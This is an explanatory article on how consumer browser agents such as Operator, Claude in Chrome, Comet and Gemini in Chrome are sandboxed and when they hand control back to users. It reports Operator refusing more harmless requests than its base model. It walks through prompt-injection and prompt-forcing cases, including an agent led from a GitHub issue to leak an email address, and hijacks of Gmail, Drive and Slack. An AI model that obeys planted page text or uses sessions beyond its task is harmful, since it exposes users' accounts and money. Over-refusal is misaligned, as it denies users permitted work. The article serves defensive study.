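# Browser agents for consumers: how they are sandboxed and when they hand control back to the user

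## What is a browser agent, and what can go wrong when it acts for a user?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating much as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a table for four or filling in a school form, and a large language model works out which page to open and which button to press. Because the agent uses the same pages as people do, it needs no special arrangement with each website. Most of its safety problems arise because it acts with the user's accounts and money on pages that strangers can write to.

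Consumer browser agents date from 23 January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, an extension that opens in a panel beside the page, in August 2025, and OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, that October. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Perplexity offers Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and Google added an agent called auto browse to Chrome in 2026. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI gave its Chrome extension control of the tabs a user already has open, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026).

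The newest services keep working while the user is away. OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers, on 29 September 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. The company has since opened them to the cheaper Plus plan, and iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that Plus subscribers in the United States can let them make purchases. In December 2026 Google began offering its agent Gemini Tasks for free in more than 190 countries and territories, though not in the European Union, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026). Auto browse reached Google's cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India the same month, according to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. In under two years, consumer agents had gone from a preview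 for some paying Americans to a free feature, in some form, of a mass-market app.

### The loop

These products work in a loop. Software around the model, which engineers call the runtime, captures the current state of the browser tab and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action from a fixed list (click, scroll, type, navigate) and any details the action needs, such as a web address or the position of a button. The runtime executes the action, captures the tab again, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for confining browser agents, describes the cycle in roughly these terms.

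OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, which describes the model behind Operator, divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. A screenshot enters the model's context (the text and images it works from), and the model then reasons in words about the next step before it acts. The loop ordinarily ends when the task is done or the user has to step in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*.

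A model can receive a page as a picture or as structured data. Operator worked from screenshots and moved a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it could attempt any page that a person could see, but it was weak at reading text. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the agent had to find a genetic sequence in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never copied the letters correctly. Newer models may well do better, but the result explains why it is harder for a screenshot-based agent to copy a long account number than to click a button marked "Buy".

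The alternative is to read the page's DOM (document object model), the tree of headings, text blocks, links and buttons from which the browser draws the page. The model gets the exact characters and can pick an element by its number in the tree instead of its position on the screen. The tree also contains text that the browser never displays. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) warns of malicious instructions in invisible elements or in a page's metadata, which a user watching the page would not see. Some products use both views. ChatGPT agent had both a visual browser and a text browser, and the extension described in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* needs one permission to read page text and another to click, type and take screenshots.

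With either view, an action alone reveals very little about its effect. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on what lies under the pointer, as Meng and colleagues point out. The page can also change after the runtime captures it and before the click lands, and attackers can cause this deliberately.

### Buying a coffee maker

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker for under 50 dollars. The first capture shows the home page of an online shop. The model selects the search box, the runtime types the search terms, and the next capture shows a page of results. A few turns later, the agent has ruled out everything over the limit and opened three product pages. The user isn't committed to anything yet, and a poor choice wastes a minute.

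To compare three cheap machines, the agent also has to read buyers' reviews, which almost anyone can write. Meng and colleagues build their threat model around an attacker who controls a product review on the shop's site but not the shop itself. The shop is genuine and its connection is encrypted, so a check on the website as a whole would find nothing wrong.

The agent chooses a machine at 44 dollars and goes to the checkout, where the shop requires a login. If the browser has no saved login for the shop, somebody has to type a password. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. If the user signed in last week and the browser kept the login, no password page appears and the agent carries on as the user. This is more convenient, but it removes a natural stopping point.

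On the payment page, the shop adds 7 dollars for delivery, bringing the total to 51. It is unclear from the request whether the user meant 50 dollars for the machine alone or for the whole order. The page has also filled in a delivery address, which may be out of date. The model places the order with the same kind of click it used to open the first product page, but for the user this click is a consequential action, a step with effects outside the browser that are costly or hard to undo. A large part of the safety design's purpose is to distinguish that click from the dozens before it.

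### Sessions, origins and the confused deputy

A website recognises a returning visitor by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores at login and sends back with each later request to that site. While the cookies remain valid, the browser is in a signed-in session, in which the site treats the browser's requests as coming from the user and asks for no password. A copied session file can therefore be nearly as useful to a thief as the password. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data and not to share them without understanding the access they give.

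A browser agent may use its own login sessions or the user's. ChatGPT agent ran its own browser, which kept cookies from any site the user had logged it into for as long as the site's policy allowed, unless the user deleted them first. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, users of the current desktop app can choose between a built-in browser with separate state and an extension that works in their existing Chrome profile with its signed-in sessions. IBTimes Australia notes that, with the right permissions, ChatGPT can use the extension to act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or LinkedIn.

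Security researchers call the power that comes with logged-in sessions ambient authority. The agent has this power because of where it runs, even though nobody granted it for the task. Buying a coffee maker takes one order at one shop, but the shop session may also let the agent change the delivery address or look through years of past orders, and other sessions in the same browser may give it access to the user's email.

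Browsers have long kept websites apart. They identify each website by its origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read another origin's data. A shop's page in one tab therefore cannot read the mail in the next tab, even though the browser is signed in to both.

That policy governs code inside pages, but a browser agent works from outside them, as a user does. It can read the shop's page and then the mail page, keep both in one context, and type information from one site into a form on another. No script has crossed a boundary between sites, so the browser can't distinguish this from a user reading two pages and filling in a form.

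In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this position by placing text in content that the agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. This works because the language model receives the user's request and the words on the page in the same context, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to read.

Meng and colleagues recount an attack on Operator that they say needed no sophisticated technique. A user asked the agent to look into an issue, a public problem report, on the software site GitHub. The stranger who wrote the issue had included instructions for the agent to go to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, collect the user's private email address, and send it to a domain the attacker controlled. The same-origin policy would have stopped the GitHub page from reading that address, but the agent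 could read it because it had the user's access.

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that someone tricks into misusing the authority it holds for someone else. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A customer without that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The usual remedy is to check each request against the authority of whoever made it. This is feasible for a compiler because the file name arrives in a known place from a known person. A browser agent, however, takes its direction from free text, some written by the user and some by strangers, and when the model proposes a click, nothing attached to the click shows whose text prompted it.

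Meng and colleagues cite the writer Simon Willison, who considers an agent vulnerable to this kind of abuse when it has access to sensitive resources, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. A browser agent meets all three conditions simply by being able to view and operate web pages.

### Four sources of harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the website, the model or the user departs from the user's legitimate purpose. This division is sound, but exposure of private data should be a separate category because it can happen even when there is no attack and the task succeeds.

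A *hostile page* may carry a prompt injection or deceive the agent as it would deceive a person, for example by imitating a login form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists data theft, unintended actions and incorrect answers as possible results. For the coffee maker, an incorrect answer could be the hardest to detect, because if a planted review steers the agent to a 49-dollar machine over a better one at 40, the order still looks successful. In OpenAI's own tests in 2025, training made its agents more resistant to injected instructions but not immune.

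An *agent's own mistake* can cause harm without any attacker. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the Operator model on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and the model was an early 2025 version without safeguards, so the error rate is weak evidence about current products. The five errors are more informative than the rate because they occurred during ordinary errands, and potentially the most harmful one, the medication reminder, involved no payment.

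A *harmful request by the user* turns the agent against third parties. OpenAI's rules for Operator prohibited fraud, spam and impersonation, among other uses, and the company trained the model to refuse such tasks. On an internal test of harms specific to agents, such as buying illicit goods, Operator refused 97 percent of requests. This caution also led it to refuse more harmless requests. On a standard test of whether a model avoids such refusals, Operator scored 55 percent, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was developed from. Refusal rates did not rise steadily from one product to the next. ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while an updated version of Operator had refused 98 percent.

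*Exposure of private data* can be as simple as an agent typing a phone number into a form where the user did not expect to give one. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of this mistake, and it passed all eight. That is enough to rule out a frequent failure, but too few tests to tell much about a rare one. Using an agent also exposes data to the company that runs it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation for its Chrome extension, the company stores the page text and screenshots that the agent reads as part of its context. If an agent opens a user's order history to check which coffee filters fit, a home address on that page is stored with the conversation too. The documentation advises against sending secrets through browser tasks unless the task requires them and the user is present to review each prompt.

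These categories overlap. The GitHub attack involved both a hostile page and a data exposure, and an agent that is misled by a false review has also made a mistake. The categories are still useful for choosing a defence, because a measure that works well against one can be useless against another.

### Sandbox and handback

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach or change, regardless of the model's output. Training a model to resist injections, or having a second model monitor the first, still relies on systems that a cleverly written text may fool. OpenAI acknowledged that many of Operator's layers of protection relied on machine learning and that robustness against deliberate attack remained an open research problem. Sandboxes are built on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail, and they limit the damage when it does. Meng and colleagues call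 the extent of this damage the "blast radius" of an injection. Their guiding principle is least privilege, which means that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires.

What a sandbox protects depends on what it isolates. A virtual machine, a software-made computer isolated from the rest of the system, can keep a malicious download away from the user's laptop, but an order placed from inside it is still binding and an email sent from inside it still arrives. GoogleWatchBlog therefore overstates the protection when it writes that Gemini Tasks runs in isolated virtual machines and presents this as absolute data security.

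Meng and colleagues discuss a narrower restriction: the agent may check out at a shop only if the total is less than 50 dollars. This rule would block the purchase of a 900-dollar espresso machine even if a planted review had taken full control of the model. But the agent could still buy the wrong coffee maker for 49 dollars, or send the right one to an old address. They acknowledge that their system checks whether the rules permit a request but does not track whether hostile text caused it.

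For harms that can still occur inside the sandbox, the designs rely on the user. A handback is any point at which the agent stops and returns a step or a decision to the user, whether the user then performs the step (a takeover) or approves it for the agent to perform (a confirmation). Only the user knows whether the 50-dollar limit included delivery, and only the user can consent to spending the money. However good the model becomes, it will still need that consent, although the user may give it in advance and in general terms. OpenAI kept handbacks in Dots, its always-on agents. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026), users can require approval for specific actions and must still change passwords themselves.

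A handback cannot replace a sandbox, because it protects only at the steps where the agent stops, and in many designs the model itself at least partly decides when to stop. The theft of the email address from Hacker News could happen between two confirmations, during what looked like ordinary browsing. Asking the user at every step would close that gap but defeat the purpose of having an agent. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* describes a default in which the agent works continuously, reviews each action for safety, and pauses only when something needs the user's approval.

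Handing control back to the user does not help when the user's own request is harmful, because the person who would approve the step is the one who asked for it. Preventing harm then depends on refusals and on limits the user cannot lift, such as OpenAI's blocks on certain websites.

Deciding whether to ask the user or act alone is harder for agents that run in the background, because the user may not be watching. When Operator stopped at a checkout in 2025, the user was probably looking at the screen. A Dot that finds the coffee maker on sale at three in the morning can hold the order until the user wakes, and perhaps lose the price, or it can act on permission given earlier. If it acts, only the limits set in advance protect the user from a bad purchase.

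## Where does the agent's browser run, and what does that isolate?

The location of a browser agent's browser sets some limits on the agent before the user types a request. Consumer products use three arrangements. Operator and ChatGPT agent used a browser on the provider's remote machine. Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet put the agent inside the browser where the user already works, as OpenAI's Atlas did until August 2026. Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's ChatGPT extension are add-ons that the user installs in an ordinary browser. The choice of arrangement greatly affects the safety of the user's computer but has less effect on the safety of their accounts.

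### A browser on the provider's machine

Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's machines, and the user's computer only displayed the session. A malicious download would have been saved to a machine that held none of the user's documents. The agent also could not reach the tabs, saved passwords or files on the user's computer.

ChatGPT agent kept the remote browser and added a terminal, a command line on which the model could run code to analyse data or build a spreadsheet. A terminal with an open internet connection would give an attacker an easy way to send out stolen data, so at launch OpenAI limited it to GET requests, the kind that fetch a file, and only for images and certain datasets, such as official government data. The limit on destinations mattered because even a GET request can leak information through text in the requested address. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the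 agent, so that an attacker could not use injected instructions to extract details from the user's earlier conversations. The company said it might revisit both restrictions.

The terminal's limits did not apply to the visual browser, which had to submit forms for tasks such as shopping and so could still send data out. Connectors, which link the agent to services such as Google Drive, gave it another route to the user's data. The agent could not reach a tax return on the user's laptop, but it could reach a copy in a connected Drive.

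### An agent inside the user's browser

A built-in agent shares its browser with the user, so it can start with whatever sessions the user has open. It may also have powers that no website has. In Chrome, Gemini appears in a side panel that loads the Gemini web app into a privileged part of the browser. According to The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026), a malicious extension that took over this panel could have used the panel's access to read local files, take screenshots of any website, and turn on the camera and microphone without the user's permission. Google has since fixed the flaw. Comet's agent could also reach local files, and researchers at the security company Zenity Labs used injected instructions to extract them and to take over accounts at the password manager 1Password, according to BeyondMachines' *AI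 Agent Vulnerabilities Enable Hijacking in Perplexity Comet Browser*.

The agent also uses the user's network connection. At home, it can open the router's settings page, and in an office, it can open internal company sites. A remote machine normally couldn't reach either of these.

Even when the browser runs locally, the provider receives whatever the agent reads. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the outside servers that run the model as a separate trust zone, where data leaves the user's control.

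### An extension

An extension works in the same browser with the same sessions, and its reach depends on the permissions the user accepts at installation, which can be broad. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) describes debugging tools in Anthropic's extension, including one that reads network requests, which may contain session identifiers, and another that runs JavaScript code in the page the user has open. Borah works for a company that sells security for AI agents, but the tools are publicly documented. OpenAI's Codex extension, launched on 8 May 2026, gave the company's coding agent access to the browser's live state, its developer tools and several tabs at once, according to AI Central.

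Chrome blocks extensions from accessing local files unless the user changes a setting, and an extension has no terminal of its own. But an extension often works with a companion program on the same computer, and that program may have access to both local files and a terminal.

| What the agent can reach | Remote browser | Built-in agent | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on the user's computer | Only those the user uploads | Yes, in Chrome and Comet | Only if the user changes a setting, or through a companion program |
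| The user's other tabs | No | Varies by product, often with permission | Yes, often with permission |
| Saved logins | Only those made in the remote browser | The user's own sessions | The user's own sessions |
| Network | The provider's | The user's | The user's |
| Terminal | On the remote machine, in ChatGPT agent | Not normally | Only through a companion program |

### What a virtual machine leaves exposed

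Suppose the user from the coffee-maker example runs the agent on a remote virtual machine and takes over once to log in to the shop. If a planted review then causes the agent to change the delivery address, the change happens on the shop's server, which the virtual machine doesn't protect. The provider can later delete the machine and any malware on it, but the new address will stay on the account. OpenAI acknowledged this problem for ChatGPT agent, saying that injected instructions might take data from a connector or from a site where the user had logged the agent in.

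The PleaseFix attacks, which Zenity disclosed, show how much damage an agent can do without harming the user's computer. In one that Borah describes, the user asked Claude in Chrome only to summarise an inbox, and the agent leaked their Gmail, shared their Google Drive, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The techniques also allowed unauthorised purchases on Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Zenity ran these attacks against agents in the user's own browser, but each of these harms occurs in an account on a company's server, so an agent on a virtual machine with the same logins could have caused them too.

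The usual security alerts might not go off either. Many services check for logins from unfamiliar places, but an agent that works inside an existing session never logs in. Borah describes the activity visible to the service as a legitimate identity moving fast.

One advantage of a remote browser is that it starts with no accounts logged in. The user adds logins one at a time and can log in to only the shop a task requires. An agent in the user's everyday browser may start with access to every account the user is already logged in to.

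### The University of Washington tests

If the agent starts with access to every session in the browser, the next line of defence would be the same-origin policy, which limits how sites can interact with each other. The policy does not automatically bind the agent, so each product's designers decide how much of that separation to rebuild. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) assumed that prompt injections will sometimes succeed and tested what seven of these products would still prevent.

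The researchers ran the tests in late January and early February 2026. They made a small page about a person called Alice who liked cats, and embedded in it a second page, from a different domain, on which Alice liked horses. An embedded page is called an iframe, and many adverts load this way. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read content from the embedded page that the browser would have kept from a script on the outer page.

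In variations on the question, koalas appeared only in a second tab, donkeys appeared only in text that the browser did not display, and pigs replaced cows if the agent loaded the page with the user's cookies. Every product mentioned pigs, so each could see pages as the signed-in user sees them, although Atlas's Agent Mode did so only after the user switched it to a logged-in setting.

| Product | Read an embedded page from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request |
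|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, after auto browse arrived |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only after permission to switch modes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
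| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Positive findings in these results are more reliable than negative ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and as absent after an agent failed at least three more times in fresh conversations. They generally could not tell whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had declined, and a model that declines a plain request may comply with a cleverer one. They tested Claude in Chrome with its "Act without asking" setting on, so the results for Claude in Chrome describe a more permissive configuration than the default.

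In Firefox, unlike the other browsers, users can see why a hostile page cannot make the model reveal text from an embedded page. When the user presses a button, the browser writes a prompt that contains the outer page's text but none of the embedded page's, and shows that prompt in the chat window. The model cannot reveal text it never received. Brave's Leo was nearly as limited, since it read other tabs only with permission and could not type into pages.

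Edge is harder to classify. Copilot answered as though embedded pages did not exist, which suggests that Edge never passed them on, but it was also the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking for permission. At the time it could not type or click, so an attacker would have had trouble getting the data out. Copilot has gained abilities since then, so the favourable result for Edge describes a more limited product. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists Copilot in Edge among five browser agents that Zenity turned against their users in August 2026 with ordinary content such as an email or a calendar invitation.

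The researchers ran the full demonstration on Atlas, using a page that contained a simplified injection and embedded a page from another site. When they asked Atlas in Agent Mode for a summary, it summarised both pages and typed the result into a form that sent data to their server. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded page taking content from the page around it. This second direction is more worrying in practice because sites that hold private data usually refuse to load inside another site's page, or load there without the user's cookies, whereas an advert on a webmail page is already embedded alongside the user's email.

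Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, because each could read an embedded page and also type into a form. However, the researchers did not have a working injection for them. When they asked the agents to take any actions the page specified, the models declined, and the researchers did not develop a stronger injection. In these products, the separation between websites was therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to hostile text, whereas the browser's own policy for separating websites holds however persuasive the attacker's page is.

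Claude in Chrome was the only agent that would run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside a page from another site, and its permissions covered every domain. The researchers put instructions in an embedded page telling Claude to alter the page around it, and Claude did so after the user confirmed. Claude in Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode would also read out a password that the screen showed only as dots. In the FAQ that accompanies the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn users about Claude in Chrome in particular because, as an extension, it can run code in this way.

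Several products save past conversations and draw on them later, which creates a weakness even without injection because facts from different sites end up in a common store. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, which it had gathered from separate pages. In real browsing, a phishing site that imitates a bank could leave a false telephone number in the agent's memory. Even if the agent recognised the site as fraudulent at the time, it might give the user that number weeks later, when asked how to reach the bank.

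The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper describes as thoughtful responses, while Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The paper also lists Perplexity as not having replied, but according to a later University of Washington article, Perplexity declined the report. OpenAI also declined it, saying the researchers had not shown an end-to-end prompt injection attack.

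OpenAI's objection is partly fair. The researchers used a simplified injection on pages they had built themselves, and they took nothing from a real account. But they were testing whether Atlas would contain an agent that an injection had already misled, and it did not. A better injection would not have changed that result. Zenity has since produced complete attacks. It reported its findings to OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026, and the flaws were still unpatched when SecurityWeek covered them in August 2026.

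Microsoft helped fund the Washington research with gifts, and its Edge browser was one of the products tested. The risk of bias seems small because the researchers published their test pages and prompts and reported Edge's unrestricted access to tabs.

A later paper, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), suggests that designers could restore much of the separation between sites. It also found frequent violations in current products, and it presents SOPGuard, an enforcement layer for the open-source browser BrowserOS. On the paper's own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero. The agent took about 2 to 6 percent longer and completed tasks about as well as before. Because the test covered one browser and used the team's own benchmark, it is better evidence that the approach is feasible than that it would withstand a determined attacker. Google's Agent Origin Sets, which limit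 the sites an agent can use for a given task, have a similar aim in Chrome.

### Commands from an unknown sender

All of this concerns hostile text the agent reads while it works. In 2026 security researchers also disclosed flaws that let an attacker give the agent orders directly, without going through a web page.

An agent that runs in the user's browser typically has two parts. The provider's web page passes on the user's requests, and a privileged component in the browser reads pages, clicks and types. The component has to accept commands from the provider's page for the product to work. In each of the flaws below, it accepted a command or a click without verifying who had sent it.

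Koi Security found the ShadowPrompt flaw, which became public in March 2026. Claude's extension accepted prompts from any address under claude.ai, including its subdomains, which are separate sites that share the main site's name. One subdomain had a bug that let outsiders run their own code there, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing*. Borah traces the bug to another company's CAPTCHA component. Any website the user visited could combine the two weaknesses to send Claude a prompt as though the user had typed it, without a click or a permission request. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41.

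On 27 April 2026, the security company LayerX reported a flaw called ClaudeBleed to Anthropic. Claude's extension checked which site a message came from but not which program on the page had sent it. Other extensions can run scripts inside the genuine claude.ai page, so a shorter list of addresses would not have prevented ClaudeBleed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes it as a "fake remote control" problem. Using an extension with no special permissions, LayerX made Claude share a file from Google Drive, send an email, and copy code from a private repository.

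Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the issue. On 6 May it released version 1.0.70, which made Claude ask for approval in its side panel, where other extensions cannot click. LayerX considered the fix partial because the extension still did not verify the sender, and LayerX found ways to start Claude in a mode that skips approval. Anthropic also blocked free-form prompts from outside and allowed only a fixed set of tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026).

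A click on the claude.ai page starts those fixed tasks. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that the Claude extension did not check whether a person or a script had made the click. It could have checked, because browsers mark clicks that page scripts generate. A rogue extension could therefore start any of nine tasks, some of which read the user's email, calendar or latest document. In the default mode the user still has to approve the task, but with "Act without asking" on, the task runs without approval.

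Manifold reported the simulated-click flaw on 21 May and received an acknowledgment the next day, according to TechRadar. The flaw was still exploitable in version 1.0.80, which Anthropic released on 7 July. Anthropic was tracking it as part of a broader issue, according to OffSeq's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious extensions trigger AI actions* (2026).

BragJack, from September 2026, shows that other companies made the same mistake as Anthropic. Gal Weizman of Forever Security used a malicious extension with the kind of permissions ad blockers use to take control of the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The details differed; Comet, for example, accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. In Weizman's demonstration, the hijacked agent opened the test account's email,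 summarised the messages and sent the summary to another address, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*.

Fixes for BragJack are better documented for some browsers than for others. Weizman reported the Gemini panel flaw in November 2025, and Google fixed it in Chrome in January 2026. Microsoft fixed Edge in version 150. Ankura (2026) states that the vendors have patched the flaws. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) lists fixed versions only for Chrome and Edge, and notes that the problems in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude had no public vulnerability identifiers. Nobody has reported a real attack that used the technique.

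Weizman calls it prompt forcing, to distinguish it from prompt injection, which requires different defences. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a product review, but a forced prompt arrives through the channel reserved for the user and nothing marks it as foreign, so better training would do little. The remedy is ordinary software engineering. LayerX recommends that the provider's page sign its requests, that the extension accept messages only from named senders, and that each approval be valid for one specific action and only once.

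Most of these flaws are less serious than they sound, because ClaudeBleed, BragJack and the simulated-click flaw all require the user to have already installed a malicious extension. An extension with permission to read every website can read Gmail without Claude. The agent adds risk when the extension has narrow permissions, because it looks harmless to the user and to Chrome's extension store reviewers but can use the agent's much wider access. ShadowPrompt was the most serious flaw because the user only had to visit a web page.

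A remote browser largely avoids this kind of attack on the privileged component, since the user's other extensions do not run there. But the user still types requests into a page in their own browser, and a malicious extension that can alter that page could presumably enter requests too. Through those requests, the extension would reach only the sites where the remote browser was signed in.

### Giving the agent fewer accounts

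Patching these flaws does not change the agent's authority, a point Borah makes about the whole category. The user can reduce that authority by giving the agent access to fewer sessions.

The simplest way to limit what the agent can reach is to run it logged out. Atlas offered this option in Agent Mode, where the agent loaded the generic version of each page without the user's cookies. Much of the coffee-maker errand needs no account. The agent can compare prices, read reviews and recommend a machine, and the user can then place the order. A planted review may still sway the recommendation, but the agent has no saved address to change and no inbox to search. The theft of a private email address from Hacker News would have failed in this mode, because the site shows that address only to its logged-in owner.

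A logged-out agent can't do anything that requires an account, such as sorting email. Users can also easily stop using logged-out mode without noticing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner observed that the logged-in setting in Atlas was persistent, so a user who switched it on for one purchase would have left it on for the next task, however trivial.

A separate browser profile is a compromise. It has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions, and most browsers let the user keep several. Someone who wants the agent to place orders can create a profile, log in only to the shop in it, and install the agent's extension only in that profile. An injected instruction then puts one account at risk instead of perhaps twenty. A rogue extension in the everyday profile can't reach the agent either, since extensions run only in the profiles where the user has installed them. The browser with separate state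 in OpenAI's desktop app provides much the same separation without the setup.

Borah recommends keeping email, cloud administration and source code out of any profile that an agent uses. For most consumers, email is the most important of these because other services send password-reset links there. An agent that can read the inbox may therefore be able to get into accounts where it was never signed in.

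Separate browser profiles protect the user's accounts but not their computer. An agent that can read local files from one profile can read the same files from another, because both are on the same disk. A virtual machine keeps the agent away from those files but doesn't protect the accounts signed in inside it, so the two measures work well together. For example, a remote browser signed in to a single shop exposes neither the user's documents nor their other accounts.

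Restricting the browser's network access, as OpenAI did for the terminal in ChatGPT agent, would further limit what the agent can reach. If the browser could connect only to the shop and the services the shop depends on, an injected instruction could not make the agent send the user's address to an attacker's server. It could still make the agent publish the address in a product review, where the attacker could read it. Neither a browser profile nor a network limit can restrict the agent to only some of the actions that the shop session allows.

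## Can fixed rules outside the model limit what the agent does?

If an agent may place an order at a shop but not change the delivery address, something has to check each action as the agent takes it. Ordinary software suits this job because text planted in a review can't mislead it. Deciding what the software should check is hard, since a click alone reveals very little about its effect.

### The gap between a click and its meaning

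Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets the agent click only at the screen position (246, 1023). The item at that position changes with the website, the state of the page and the screen resolution, so the rule might allow a purchase on one page and block a harmless link on the next. They use the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between the user's wishes, which concern orders and emails, and the agent's tools, which take coordinates and keys as input.

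A rule against navigating to a web address does not reliably keep an agent off that site. The GitHub attack on Operator sent the agent to Hacker News, so the obvious countermeasure is to bar the agent from navigating there. When Meng and colleagues tried such a restriction on the open-source agent Browser Use, the agent still reached the site by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. The rule covered the agent's "navigate" command but not clicks on links. Too many sequences of actions lead to any given page for anyone to list and block them all.

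Attackers can exploit the gap. In a branch steering attack, the attacker manipulates elements of the page so that a step in the agent's plan triggers a different action, which is valid on the site but which the user never intended. A rule about clicks would allow it because the click itself is legitimate. A rule works better at a point that every route has to pass through, such as when the browser loads a new site or sends a request to a server.

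### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google chose the first of these points for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which confines the agent to websites that are relevant to its current task. The model that plans the task proposes the origins it wants to use, and a separate component, the gating function, decides which of them the task needs. Chrome keeps the approved origins in two sets for the session:

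- On a *read-only* origin, the agent may read content but may not click or type.
- On a *read-writable* origin, it may do both.

If a user asks the agent to consult a product-testing site and then buy a coffee maker from a particular shop, the testing site would be read-only and the shop read-writable. The agent could carry information from the testing site to the shop, but it could not post anything on the testing site or open the user's email. Chrome would also withhold from the model any content from other origins, such as the text of an unrelated advert embedded in the shop's page.

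The sets can grow as a task changes. When the model tries to open a site outside the readable set, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that checks proposed actions against the user's goal, judges whether the site is relevant. Chrome adds the origin and starts the navigation only if the site passes. The same check applies when a page redirects the tab to a new origin. The detour through DuckDuckGo should therefore not help an attacker, because Chrome checks the destination however the tab gets there. Another rule limits addresses the model writes itself to known, public ones, since an invented address could carry private data to an attacker's server.

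The gating function never receives untrusted web content, so instructions planted in a review cannot reach it directly. The planning model may use pages that the user explicitly shared in the session, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin. Agent Origin Sets are therefore only partly a fixed rule, because the browser enforces the boundary but a model decides whether to extend it to a new site. An attacker who has misled the planning model could still try to make it propose a site that sounds relevant.

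Parker wrote in December 2025 that Google's first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set, which limits where the agent can act. The design's protection against reading unrelated content depends on the read-only set. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a few weeks later, Gemini in Chrome still read an embedded page from another site, which fits this account. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post for business customers, that Chrome was limiting agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". He did not mention a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces one.

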